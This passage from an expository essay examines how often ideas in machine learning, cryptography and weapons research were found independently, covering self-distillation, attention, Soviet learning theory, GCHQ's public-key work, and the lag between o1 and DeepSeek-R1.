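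The two teams probably worked independently, but the evidence is weaker than for flow matching. Google and DeepMind had the same parent company, so people could have shared the idea informally. Both papers also use the name "speculative sampling". The name may have spread from one team to the other, or both may have adapted it from speculative execution, in which a processor starts on work it might not need. Leviathan and colleagues give that technique as their inspiration. Both teams' methods also had a common predecessor. In 2018, Mitchell Stern and colleagues proposed drafting several tokens and checking them in parallel. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier methods of this type either worked only when the model always picked its most likely token, distorted the results, or dealt with other kinds of data. In 2022 and 2023, therefore, the two teams found only the exact rule for accepting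 drafted tokens.

In a smaller case, from June 2023, a hobbyist and researchers at Meta published the same method for extending language models to longer texts within days of each other. Many language models mark each token's position by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that grows with the position, and they do badly on texts longer than those they trained on. The hobbyist, a pseudonymous developer called kaiokendev, found that the positions in a longer text could be scaled down to fit the range used in training. For a model trained on 2,048 tokens, dividing every position by four turns position 8,000 into 2,000, and a little further training adapts the model to the closer spacing. The Meta researchers tested the method on models of up to 65 billion weights and wrote that they had learned of kaiokendev's blog post just before release. They could hardly have run those tests in the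 time since the post appeared. But both were adapting the LLaMA models, which Meta had released only that February, and image researchers already stretched position codes in a similar way.

### On-policy self-distillation

In distillation, a student model is trained to match a teacher model's probabilities for the next token. On-policy self-distillation uses the same model as both student and teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution.

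1. The model, as student, receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The same model, as teacher, receives the question, the extra information and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position in the student's answer, it only calculates how likely each possible next token is.
3. The program compares the teacher's probabilities with the student's at every position.
4. It changes the weights so that the student's probabilities move towards the teacher's, while treating the teacher's as fixed.

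*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to write a program that lists the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes a range ending in "n + 1", which includes *n*, and then receives feedback not to include *n*. Acting as teacher with this feedback, the model disagrees with its original answer at the "+ 1" and hardly anywhere else. After many rounds, the model does better on such questions without the extra information.

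Suppose that after writing "n" the student gave "+" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the gap, is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. It is zero at positions where the two agree, so the correction applies to the mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward would penalize every token in the failed program equally.

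The method combines two older ideas. The table sorts distillation methods by who the teacher is and whose text the student trains on.

| | Student trains on the teacher's text | Student trains on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher is a separate model | Ordinary distillation, 2015 | On-policy distillation, by 2024 |
| Teacher is the same model with extra information | Context distillation, 2021–22 | On-policy self-distillation, early 2026 |

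By 2024 only the bottom right cell looked empty, and anyone who knew both neighbouring methods could see what belonged there. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes its method as a bridge between those two lines of work. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea of correcting a learner in situations its own actions lead to back to DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning method.

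Several papers filled the cell within weeks. The paper by Hübotter's team, *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) appeared in January. Ye's paper and *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) followed in February.

| Paper | What the teacher also sees | Main institutions | Authors shared with another paper here |
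|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | A worked solution | UCLA, Meta | None |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | An expert's example answer | MIT, ETH Zurich | Hübotter, Shenfeld |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Error messages, or a successful attempt | ETH Zurich | Hübotter, Shenfeld |
| Penaloza and colleagues | A stronger model's actions, or hints drawn from them | ServiceNow, Mila | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Notes from earlier problems, or long instructions | Microsoft | None |

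Shenfeld and colleagues write that two other papers, Zhao's and Hübotter's, proposed the algorithm "concurrently and independently". Hübotter's paper can't literally be independent of Shenfeld's, because Jonas Hübotter and Idan Shenfeld are authors of both. According to the contribution statement in Hübotter's paper, Hübotter conceived the project in summer 2025, inspired by a colleague's remark about distillation from strong teachers, and Shenfeld joined in December and helped develop the core algorithm. These two papers should therefore count as one discovery. Zhao's paper shares no authors with them and was published in the same month, so it is a good candidate for a second.

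The February papers are less certain to be independent discoveries. Penaloza and colleagues say they took the name "self-distillation" from the January papers, so they had read them before publishing. But they had also collected almost 18,000 successful runs from a stronger model and built a second training method around the same kind of teacher, which suggests that their project was already well under way. Ye's team lists the January papers and Penaloza's as concurrent. The five papers therefore contain between two and four independent discoveries.

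On-policy self-distillation may have been discovered before early 2026, in work that attracted less attention. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on in-context editing, a way of changing the facts stored in a model, which had already trained a model on its own text to match how it behaves when given extra context. They say that applying this to reasoning was new, but an engineer with the editing paper could probably have built the reasoning version. Hübotter's team cites another 2025 paper that used on-policy self-distillation in simple grid worlds.

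*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method close to that of Hübotter and colleagues, and also calls it self-distillation. The model writes a second attempt after reading feedback and is then trained to produce that attempt first time. This raised accuracy on one set of logic puzzles to 80 percent, against 37 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. But the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so the method belongs in the bottom left cell of the table. The difference mattered when Hübotter and colleagues tried a basic method of that type on programming problems, where it reached 42.7 percent, compared with 48.8 percent for their own.

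Teams that had found the same idea also had different practical problems to solve after writing down the loss. Hübotter's team found that training broke down if the teacher was the current model, so they made the teacher change more slowly than the student. Zhao's team froze the teacher at its starting weights and capped the influence of any single word, because stylistic words such as connectives were outweighing the mathematical ones. Shenfeld's team derived a form of the divergence weighted by the student's probabilities, but got better results when they weighted it by the teacher's.

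It is unclear whether the method could have worked before models improved. It depends on the model making good use of the extra information, and Hübotter's team found that its advantage over reinforcement learning grew with model size and disappeared in a small, older model. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, however, the smallest model gained most, scoring 43.4 percent on competition mathematics against 37.7 for reinforcement learning. The largest scored 64.8 against 64.0. These are the best scores reached during training, so they overstate the performance of both methods. Other researchers have since tested whether AI agents could reinvent the method.

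### Results that came back after decades

The multiplicative weights method combines advice from many sources. A forecaster gives each of *n* experts a weight of 1, follows the weighted majority, and halves the weight of every expert who turns out to be wrong. Whenever the forecaster makes a mistake, experts with at least half the total weight were wrong, so the total falls to at most three quarters of what it was. After *M* mistakes it is at most *n*(3/4)<sup>*M*</sup>. The best expert, who has made *m* mistakes, still has a weight of (1/2)<sup>*m*</sup>, which can't exceed the total. Rearranging gives

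*M* ≤ (*m* + log<sub>2</sub> *n*) / log<sub>2</sub>(4/3).

With 16 experts, the best of whom errs 10 times, the forecaster errs at most 33 times, without knowing in advance whom to trust.

Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published this version in 1989. Optimisation researchers used almost the same rule in the early 1990s to find approximate solutions to large systems of inequalities, and George Brown had studied a related method for solving games around 1950. Sanjeev Arora, Elad Hazan and Satyen Kale collected these and other versions in a 2012 survey and showed that one short argument covers most of them. Each field knew its own version of the method. Someone who lost the machine learning version could have found another in an optimisation journal, if they had thought to look there.

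Associative memories, which recall a whole pattern from a damaged copy, have a more contentious history. To store a pattern of +1s and −1s, the program sets the weight between each pair of units to the product of their values. During recall, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and takes the sign of the total as its new value. Suppose the stored pattern is (+1, −1, +1, +1) and the third value has flipped to −1. The weights into the third unit are +1, −1 and +1, the same as the other units' values. Each product is therefore +1 and the total is 3, so the unit flips back to +1.

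In 1972, Shun-ichi Amari analysed the type of network now called a Hopfield network. The physicist William Little published a related model in 1974, and John Hopfield published his in 1982. When Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Hinton, Schmidhuber objected that Amari had published the network ten years before Hopfield.

Schmidhuber is right about the memory itself by the engineer's test, since an engineer could have built one from Amari's 1972 paper. Hopfield added an energy, a single number that never rises as the units update one at a time, which proves that the network settles. The same formula describes magnets, and it brought many physicists into the field. But Hopfield's work is a poor example of independent discovery, because his 1982 paper cites Little and two of Amari's articles from the late 1970s, though not the one from 1972. A better example is from 1972,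 when Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and James Anderson in the United States separately published a simpler memory that stores pairs of patterns.

Double descent is a finding about how a model's error changes as it gets more adjustable numbers, or parameters. Textbooks taught that error on new data falls and then rises, because the model starts to fit noise. In 2018 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that the error often falls a second time once the model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Linear regression shows why. With 100 examples, *p* independent, normally distributed inputs and the smallest weights that fit the data best, noise in the examples adds an error that rises with *p* below 99, where it is *p*/(99 − *p*) times the noise variance, and falls with *p* above 101, where it is 100/(*p* − 101) times the noise variance.

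| Number of inputs, *p* | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added error, as a multiple of the noise variance | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The error rises sharply when there are about as many inputs as examples, because only one set of weights fits the examples, and it has to fit all the noise in them too. With many more inputs, the program can find a smoother fit.

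Marco Loog and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that F. Vallet and colleagues had described the peak and the second fall in 1989, and that physicists and pattern recognition researchers had studied them in the 1990s. The result stayed in specialist papers for almost thirty years. One likely reason is that people who saw their error rising stopped adding parameters, or used standard techniques for restraining the weights, which flatten the peak. Belkin's team rediscovered the effect and also found that it occurs in large neural networks and decision forests. An engineer would not have learned this from the earlier work, which dealt mostly with simple linear models.

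### Adversarial networks and attention

The strength of Schmidhuber's claims to have anticipated two of the best-known ideas in modern AI depends on how much later inventors had to add. In a generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, one network produces fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones, and each is trained against the other. Schmidhuber calls this a special case of a system he described in 1990, in which a controller chooses actions and a second network predicts their consequences. The predictor is trained to reduce its errors and the controller to increase them, so the controller learns to choose actions whose consequences the predictor can't yet predict.

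The older system becomes the newer one if each action is an image and the environment returns 1 when the image belongs to a given collection and 0 when it doesn't. One network then maximizes the quantity that the other minimizes, as Schmidhuber says. But choosing that environment is most of the invention. The predictor also has to be shown real images, because the controller's own images would almost never be in the collection. The 1990 paper fails the engineer's test because a scheme for exploring the world gives no hint that it could produce realistic photographs. Olli Niemitalo came much closer in a 2010 blog post, which proposed training a generator against a discriminator to fill in missing data. Niemitalo never built it, and Goodfellow's version also gave the generator random input, which lets it produce many different images.

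The claim about attention is stronger. Attention lets a network look back over earlier items in a sequence. Each item has a key *k*, a list of numbers that serves as its label, and a value *v*, which is its content. A query *q* describes what the network is looking for. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed a network that learns to program the weights of a second one, called fast weights because they change at every step. In modern notation, the program adds the product of value and key to a weight matrix and reads the matrix with the query:

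*W*<sub>*t*</sub> = *W*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *v*<sub>*t*</sub>*k*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>⊤</sup>, output = *W*<sub>*t*</sub>*q*.

If *W* starts at zero, the output is Σ *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*k*<sub>*i*</sub>·*q*), the sum of the stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the query. This is linear attention. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) with values (2, 3) and (5, 1) give a matrix with rows (2, 5) and (3, 1). Multiplying this matrix by the query (0.9, 0.1) gives (2.3, 2.8). Calculating attention directly gives the same result, because the query matches the two keys by 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.9 × (2, 3) + 0.1 × (5, 1) = (2.3, 2.8). Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber set out this equivalence in 2021, a year after Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues showed that linear attention can run step by step with a fixed-size memory.

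The transformer uses softmax attention, which raises e to the power of each match and divides each result by their total. If the query grows tenfold to (9, 1), linear attention gives ten times the old output, (23, 28). Softmax gives the first item 99.97 percent of the weight and returns almost exactly (2, 3), so it can pick one item out of thousands. A transformer also keeps every key and value, while linear attention stores them all in a matrix of fixed size. With keys of 100 numbers, at most 100 items can have keys that don't overlap, and beyond that the stored values mix. The 1991 design also lacked the transformer's several parallel attention heads, the ordinary layers between them and the ability to train on all positions of a text at once.

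An engineer with the 1991 paper could build linear attention, but would need several more ideas to build a transformer. If a matching formula were enough for credit, Kohonen and Anderson would also deserve it, because their 1972 memory models already stored pairs by adding *vk*<sup>⊤</sup> to a matrix. Schmidhuber added a network that learned, by gradient descent, what to write into the memory. It is fair to credit him with that substantial idea, but not with the transformer.

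### Ideas with one known origin

Nobody is known to have found the transformer independently of the Google team that published it in June 2017. Its main ingredients were recent, with softmax attention dating from 2014 and the techniques that make deep stacks of layers trainable from 2015 and 2016. The paper spread so fast that no other team had the chance to combine them independently, so the case is almost no evidence of how long a second discovery would have taken.

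Dropout is a better counter-example to the view that ideas appear as soon as they become possible. It switches off a random selection of units at each training step, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. It needs only a random number generator and a network that backpropagation can train. Both existed in 1986, but Hinton's group didn't publish dropout until 2012. In 1990 Stephen Hanson had proposed adding random noise to the weights, and he later argued that dropout was a special case of this. The delay was shorter if the two methods are similar enough to count as the same idea.

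Residual connections took even longer to find, almost thirty years, although the algebra is simple. They add a layer's input to its output, so a layer computes *x* + *f*(*x*) instead of *f*(*x*), and a signal can pass through a hundred layers without fading. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published them in December 2015. Schmidhuber's group had published a more elaborate version that May, and He's team described it as concurrent work. Probably few people had needed residual connections earlier, because hardly anyone was training networks deep enough for fading signals to be a problem.

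These cases are hand-picked, so like the historical lists of multiples, they can't be used to estimate how often ideas are rediscovered. Most of the evidence that the discoveries were independent also comes from the discoverers. The self-distillation papers show that such statements need to be checked against the list of authors.

The quick multiples are also limited as evidence because the teams in each case started from the same recent work and took a short step beyond it. Kaiokendev and Meta's researchers both had LLaMA, and everyone who found self-distillation could read about context distillation and on-policy distillation. These cases are good evidence that a missing step would soon be found again if the work around it survived. They are much weaker evidence that a lost foundation would be found again, because if the transformer and everything built on it had vanished, nobody would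 have been looking for a way to speed it up.

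## Divided research communities and secret methods

When war broke out in 1914, scientists in Britain, France and later the United States lost much of their contact with colleagues in Germany and Austria-Hungary. International conferences stopped or admitted only one side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. If ideas appear as soon as the knowledge and tools for them exist, the two camps should have kept making much the same discoveries separately.

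Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the split between the camps using papers from 160 leading journals. Among citations to work from the preceding five years, the share that went to the enemy camp fell after 1914 by 0.22 relative to the share that went to the scientists' own country. They report this as a decline of 85 percent, but that figure includes the rise in home citations. The shares for home, allied and enemy research add up to one, so their estimates imply that the enemy share itself fell from about a quarter to about an eighth. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not drop, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the new work and not simply refusing to cite it.

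They then compared titles with latent semantic analysis, a technique that treats words as related if they tend to occur together. A title containing "manifold" counts as close to one containing "topology" even if they share no words. For each paper, they found the most similar recent title from its own country, from allied countries and from enemy countries. After 1914, similarity to the closest enemy title fell by 0.47 standard deviations relative to similarity to the closest home title. The gap was widest during the post-war boycott, and similarity did not return to its pre-war level until 1930. Papers from neutral countries showed no such change. Leaving out chemistry, where many leading scientists worked on poison gas, made little difference to the results.

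So the camps moved on to different problems. Fields that had relied on research from the enemy camp also slowed down. American biochemists, who had depended on German work, published about 30 percent fewer papers a year than expected from the record of American biologists, who had relied more on research at home. If the biochemists could have quickly worked out the missing German results themselves, their output should have fallen less. But titles are a crude measure of discovery, and a difference of half a standard deviation leaves a great deal of overlap. Iaria and colleagues did not count how many specific results both camps found.

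### Soviet and American mathematics

The Soviet Union kept its mathematicians apart from the West for much longer. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* describes controls on letters, travel and foreign publication that lasted, with varying strictness, from 1922 to 1992. In 1936 the authorities accused Nikolai Luzin, a leading Moscow mathematician, of saving his best results for foreign journals. Stalin spared his life, but Soviet mathematicians then began to publish almost exclusively in Russian and at home.

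By the late 1980s the Soviet Union and the United States had different specialities. Americans published about three times as many papers overall, so if both countries had divided their work among fields in the same proportions, every field would have had about 0.33 Soviet papers for each American one. The actual ratio was 1.4 in integral equations and 0.06 in statistics. Some of this difference came from money and politics, since the Soviet Union had less to spend on computers, and its statisticians had to handle sensitive data. Much of it came from individuals such as Andrey Kolmogorov, who attracted gifted students to probability and related fields in Moscow for four decades. The United States had no equivalent group.

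In the early 1960s, Sergei Novikov in Moscow and William Browder in the United States independently found much the same way to classify high-dimensional manifolds, which generalize curved surfaces. Borjas and Doran therefore go too far when they write that Soviet mathematicians never replicated American work from the 1950s on manifolds. However, Novikov and Browder had both read the earlier American results, so they were building on the same work.

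In the best-known example of a long gap, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and nobody he asked in America could help. According to his account, quoted in New Things Under the Sun, a Soviet visitor could, because Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. This is one anecdote, told by someone delighted with the visitors. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Borjas and Doran find no evidence that they greatly increased the total output of mathematics. The West may have been missing fewer important results than the anecdote suggests, or a fixed number of jobs and journal pages may have limited what the newcomers could add.

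### Machine learning on both sides of the Iron Curtain

Soviet and Western researchers were never fully separated. Soviet researchers took up machine learning partly because of Rosenblatt's perceptron, and Western publishers translated several of the Soviet journals they wrote for. Apart from the Soviet versions of backpropagation, three lines of work stand out.

In 1964 Mark Aizerman, Emmanuel Braverman and Lev Rozonoer, at a control engineering institute in Moscow, published what people now call the kernel trick. A straight line can't separate points inside a circle from points outside it, but it can once the program adds squares and products of the coordinates as extra inputs. These extra inputs soon become too numerous, but many learning rules need only the inner product of each pair of examples, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A kernel is a function that gives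 the inner product of the expanded examples without expanding them. One kernel squares the ordinary inner product, which for the examples (1, 2) and (3, 1) gives (1 × 3 + 2 × 1)² = 25. Expanding each example (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) into (*x*<sub>1</sub>², √2 *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>²) gives the same answer, 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. With 1,000 inputs, each expanded example has 500,500 entries, while the kernel needs only 1,001 multiplications.

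The closest independent Western work is by George Kimeldorf and Grace Wahba at Wisconsin, who showed around 1970 that the best smooth curve through noisy data is a weighted sum of kernels. They were fitting curves rather than classifying examples, but both groups built on an older mathematical theory of kernels.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked at the same Moscow institute. They asked when a rule that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Their answer depends on what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three points in all eight ways but four points in at most 14 of the 16 ways, so their VC dimension is 3. If the dimension is *d*, the family can label *n* points in at most

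C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *d*)

ways, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For lines and 100 points, the limit is 166,751, whereas the number of conceivable labellings is about 10<sup>30</sup>. A line that fits 100 examples is therefore unlikely to have done so by luck.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis announced this work in 1968 and published it in full in 1971. In 1972 Norbert Sauer in Canada and Saharon Shelah in Israel each published essentially the same counting result. Sauer was answering a question from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Shelah needed it for mathematical logic. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theory of learning had no counterpart until 1984, when Leslie Valiant at Harvard published a different formal theory. American researchers then extended Valiant's theory using the VC dimension, which they took from the Soviet papers.

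In Kyiv, Alexey Ivakhnenko trained networks one layer at a time from 1965. Each candidate unit takes two inputs, *u* and *v*, and fits a formula with six adjustable numbers:

*y* = *a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*u* + *a*<sub>2</sub>*v* + *a*<sub>3</sub>*u*² + *a*<sub>4</sub>*v*² + *a*<sub>5</sub>*uv*.

Ten inputs make 45 pairs and so 45 candidates. The program fits each one directly to the desired output, keeps those that do best on separate data, and uses their outputs as inputs to the next layer. It stops when another layer no longer helps. Every unit has a target, which avoids the problem that Rosenblatt and Widrow could not solve. Schmidhuber counts the resulting networks as the first working deep networks. The closest Western method is probably cascade-correlation, which Scott Fahlman and Christian Lebiere published in 1990. It also adds hidden units in stages and then freezes them,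 but it differs in training each new unit to track the remaining error.

| Soviet work | Nearest work elsewhere | Gap | Same idea? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1968–71 | Sauer; Shelah, 1972 | 1–4 years | Yes |
| Kernel trick, 1964 | Kimeldorf and Wahba, about 1970 | About 6 years | Same mathematics, different use |
| Theory of when learning generalises, 1968–71 | Valiant, 1984 | 13–16 years | Partly |
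| Layer-by-layer training, 1965 | Fahlman and Lebiere, 1990 | 25 years | Partly |

The long gaps are poor evidence that the ideas were hard to find. Ivakhnenko described an eight-layer network in an American engineering journal in 1971, so Western researchers could have read about it, but most weren't looking for such a method. Even the Soviet researchers failed to combine two ideas that came from the same institute. By 1964 Aizerman's kernels were in print, and Vapnik and his colleagues had published a rule that places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. In 1992, 28 years later, Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik, by then at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, combined the two to make the support vector machine, one of the leading methods of the next decade.

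### Secret cryptography

Governments sometimes keep a method secret, which separates researchers more completely than the Iron Curtain did. The best-documented cases come from cryptography, because agencies and companies later released the dates of their discoveries.

With an ordinary cipher, sender and receiver must first agree on a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The receiver could hand out a key for locking messages and keep a different key for unlocking them, but Ellis had no practical way to do it. In late 1973 Clifford Cocks, a new recruit trained in number theory, heard about the problem from a colleague and solved it in an evening. Malcolm Williamson found another method a few months later.

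Cocks's method is a special case of the one now called RSA. In a toy example of RSA, the receiver publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and transmits the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4. Working out the secret number 7 requires the factors of 33. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long was far beyond any computer of the time.

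Outside GCHQ, Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a weaker scheme in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, together with Williamson's method. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found RSA in 1977. GCHQ said nothing publicly about its work until 1997, and nobody has produced evidence that it leaked to the Americans. The American results look like true rediscoveries, made about two to six years after GCHQ's.

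Nearly four years passed at GCHQ between Ellis's proof and Cocks's answer because very few people had heard the question. Cocks needed only an evening to answer it. After Diffie and Hellman published the same question, Rivest's group answered it within about a year. GCHQ also made little use of its discovery, because its computers were too slow to run the method conveniently and GCHQ needed it less than the businesses that were starting to connect their computers.

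Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of the open literature for much longer. It attacks a cipher by encrypting many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looking for differences that appear in the results more often than expected by chance. An IBM team knew the attack by 1974, while it was designing the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher for American government and business use. The team chose the cipher's lookup tables to resist the attack and, after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994. The NSA apparently knew the attack before IBM did, so IBM's discovery was probably also a rediscovery, though it is unknown how many years later it came.

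During those 16 years, the cipher's public tables contained a clue. Critics noticed that the tables were not random, and many suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness. An outsider who asked what attack the tables were meant to stop would have been close to discovering the secret, but few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s.

### The hydrogen bomb in five countries

In 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller worked out the two-stage hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a separate fusion stage. The United States tested one in November 1952, and four other countries later tested their own.

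| Country | First fission test | First full two-stage test | Years after the US test | Years after its own fission test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | – | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1955 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Britain | 1952 | 1957 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 14.6 | 2.7 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 15.8 | 8.5 |

The lags, measured from the American test, run from three years to nearly sixteen, and they depend heavily on when a country started and how hard it tried. Most of China's lag passed before it had a fission bomb. It then needed less than three years, the fastest of the five. France took the longest, although it knew throughout that such a bomb was possible. For much of that time, its effort was smaller and less politically urgent.

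None of the four countries that followed the United States is a clear case of independent reinvention, because all of them knew that a hydrogen bomb worked. Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence an early American proposal in 1948, and historians disagree about how much it helped. British scientists analysed fallout from foreign tests. According to French accounts, a British official told France in 1967 which of its candidate designs was correct. There is least evidence of outside help with the two-stage idea in China's case, but its scientists also knew that three other countries had succeeded.

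### Inventions under secrecy orders

During the Second World War, the US patent office could order inventors to keep an invention secret, and those who disobeyed risked prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied more than 11,000 of these orders, about one for every 25 patent applications. They covered technologies including radar, synthetic rubber and cryptography. The government lifted nearly all of them on November 30, 1945. An order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on applications from 1940 and 1941, but almost nothing for those from 1945.

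These delays show how long the government kept the inventions secret, not how long outsiders needed to find them. Gross looked for signs that the ideas were spreading anyway by tracing 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patent applications, nearly 100 of which came from secret applications. Up to 1945, the words from secret applications were no more common in other patents and in books than the words from open applications. Use of the words from secret applications jumped as soon as the secrecy orders ended. Gross concludes that the policy kept sensitive technology out of public view.

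Other people may still have had the ideas, but an independent inventor would probably have used a different word. "Radar" is one of the new words, but several countries had developed radar separately in the 1930s, and the British called it RDF. If an American reinvented a secret device and applied for a patent, the patent office would probably have made that application secret too.

Gross's data are better evidence of the damage to later work. Later patents from firms without wartime research contracts were less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for longer. The difference was concentrated in patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded. The secrecy seems to have held back follow-up inventions for a few years without ending whole lines of research, but inventors caught up only after the government had released the details.

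### OpenAI's o1 and the models that followed

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. It was the first widely known reasoning model, a language model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that accuracy rose with both more training and more time spent on each answer. It published a few complete chains as examples, but the product showed users only summaries. OpenAI did not explain how it rewarded the model, which algorithm or data it used, or whether the model searched through alternative answers.

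Outsiders had two popular guesses about how o1 worked. One was that it explored a tree of possible steps, like a chess program. The other was that a second model graded each step of its reasoning, a technique OpenAI had published research on in 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried both and reported in its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1 that neither had worked well enough at scale.

DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program checks only whether the final result is right and in the required format. The training program then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and each earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. A correct answer scores (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and a wrong one about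 −0.6. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. With this method alone, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from 15.6 to 71 percent on a difficult American mathematics competition and learned to write longer chains of reasoning without examples of them.

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published its paper on Kimi k1.5 in the same week. Moonshot also did without tree search and step-by-step marking, and it discouraged needlessly long answers. Neither team had to invent everything. DeepSeek had published its group comparison in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and in November 2024 the Allen Institute for AI described training with automatically checked answers. The announcement of o1 added the news that this general approach was worth a great deal of computing power. DeepSeek already had the algorithm,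 so the announcement mainly helped it recognize the approach's value.

Some of the secret may also have leaked. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately but said that its training data included web pages with text generated by those models. Because OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, DeepSeek could not easily have copied it in bulk, and R1-Zero's improvement is hard to explain by copying alone. But R1-Zero's starting model may have been trained on other models' worked solutions found online, so R1-Zero isn't a clean case of independent rediscovery. Employees who changed jobs or talked to friends may also have revealed parts of the method, but outsiders can't check this.

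The two papers came just over four months after OpenAI announced o1, and DeepSeek had released a preview model after ten weeks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) repeats hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks, which a company already working on something similar could have done. OpenAI must have known the method for some time before the announcement. In November 2023 Reuters reported a breakthrough in mathematical reasoning inside OpenAI, called Q*. If that was an early version of the same work, the method stayed secret for at least 14 months before anyone published a comparable recipe.

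Epoch AI compares this case with AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind program that won a protein-structure contest in late 2020. A small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold, within about seven months, knowing the outline of DeepMind's design but not the exact network, the loss or the training techniques. The outline was enough to get close, but the missing details still mattered, as RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

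### How long AI companies keep their secrets

There are no good measurements of how long algorithmic secrets typically last. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. This range is a judgement that draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, and no dated cases support it.

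Their explanation of why secrets differ is more useful. They say outsiders can notice some ideas, such as reasoning models, from the product, while a small change to the training procedure may leave no visible trace. Rivals can try to reproduce something they have noticed, but they don't know to look for a hidden trick, so the short lag after o1 is a poor guide to how long hidden tricks last. The report also warns that important ideas can be small enough to leak in a casual conversation. A leaked secret has not been rediscovered, so even a good measurement of how long secrets last would overstate how quickly people reinvent them.

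Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* argues that AI companies don't have many important algorithmic secrets. Its main evidence is that models with published weights are not far behind closed ones, although their developers have less computing power and worse data. This is a reasonable argument against the view that any single secret is decisive. But open developers may have kept up by finding different improvements or by training on the closed models' outputs, without rediscovering the same secrets.

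Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much secret methods improve performance. They estimated how much performance each company got from a given amount of training computation, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its computation as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. For the best models, though, computation explained 80 to 90 percent of performance.

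The company differences include much more than secret algorithms. Microsoft trained its small models heavily on text written by larger ones, and the estimates leave out the computation that produced the text. The estimates also can't show how long an advantage lasted, because Mertens and colleagues give each company one fixed advantage for the whole period. If a company had a useful trick for six months before its rivals caught up, most of the effect would end up in the variation that their model doesn't explain. That variation is large. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release date, one at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

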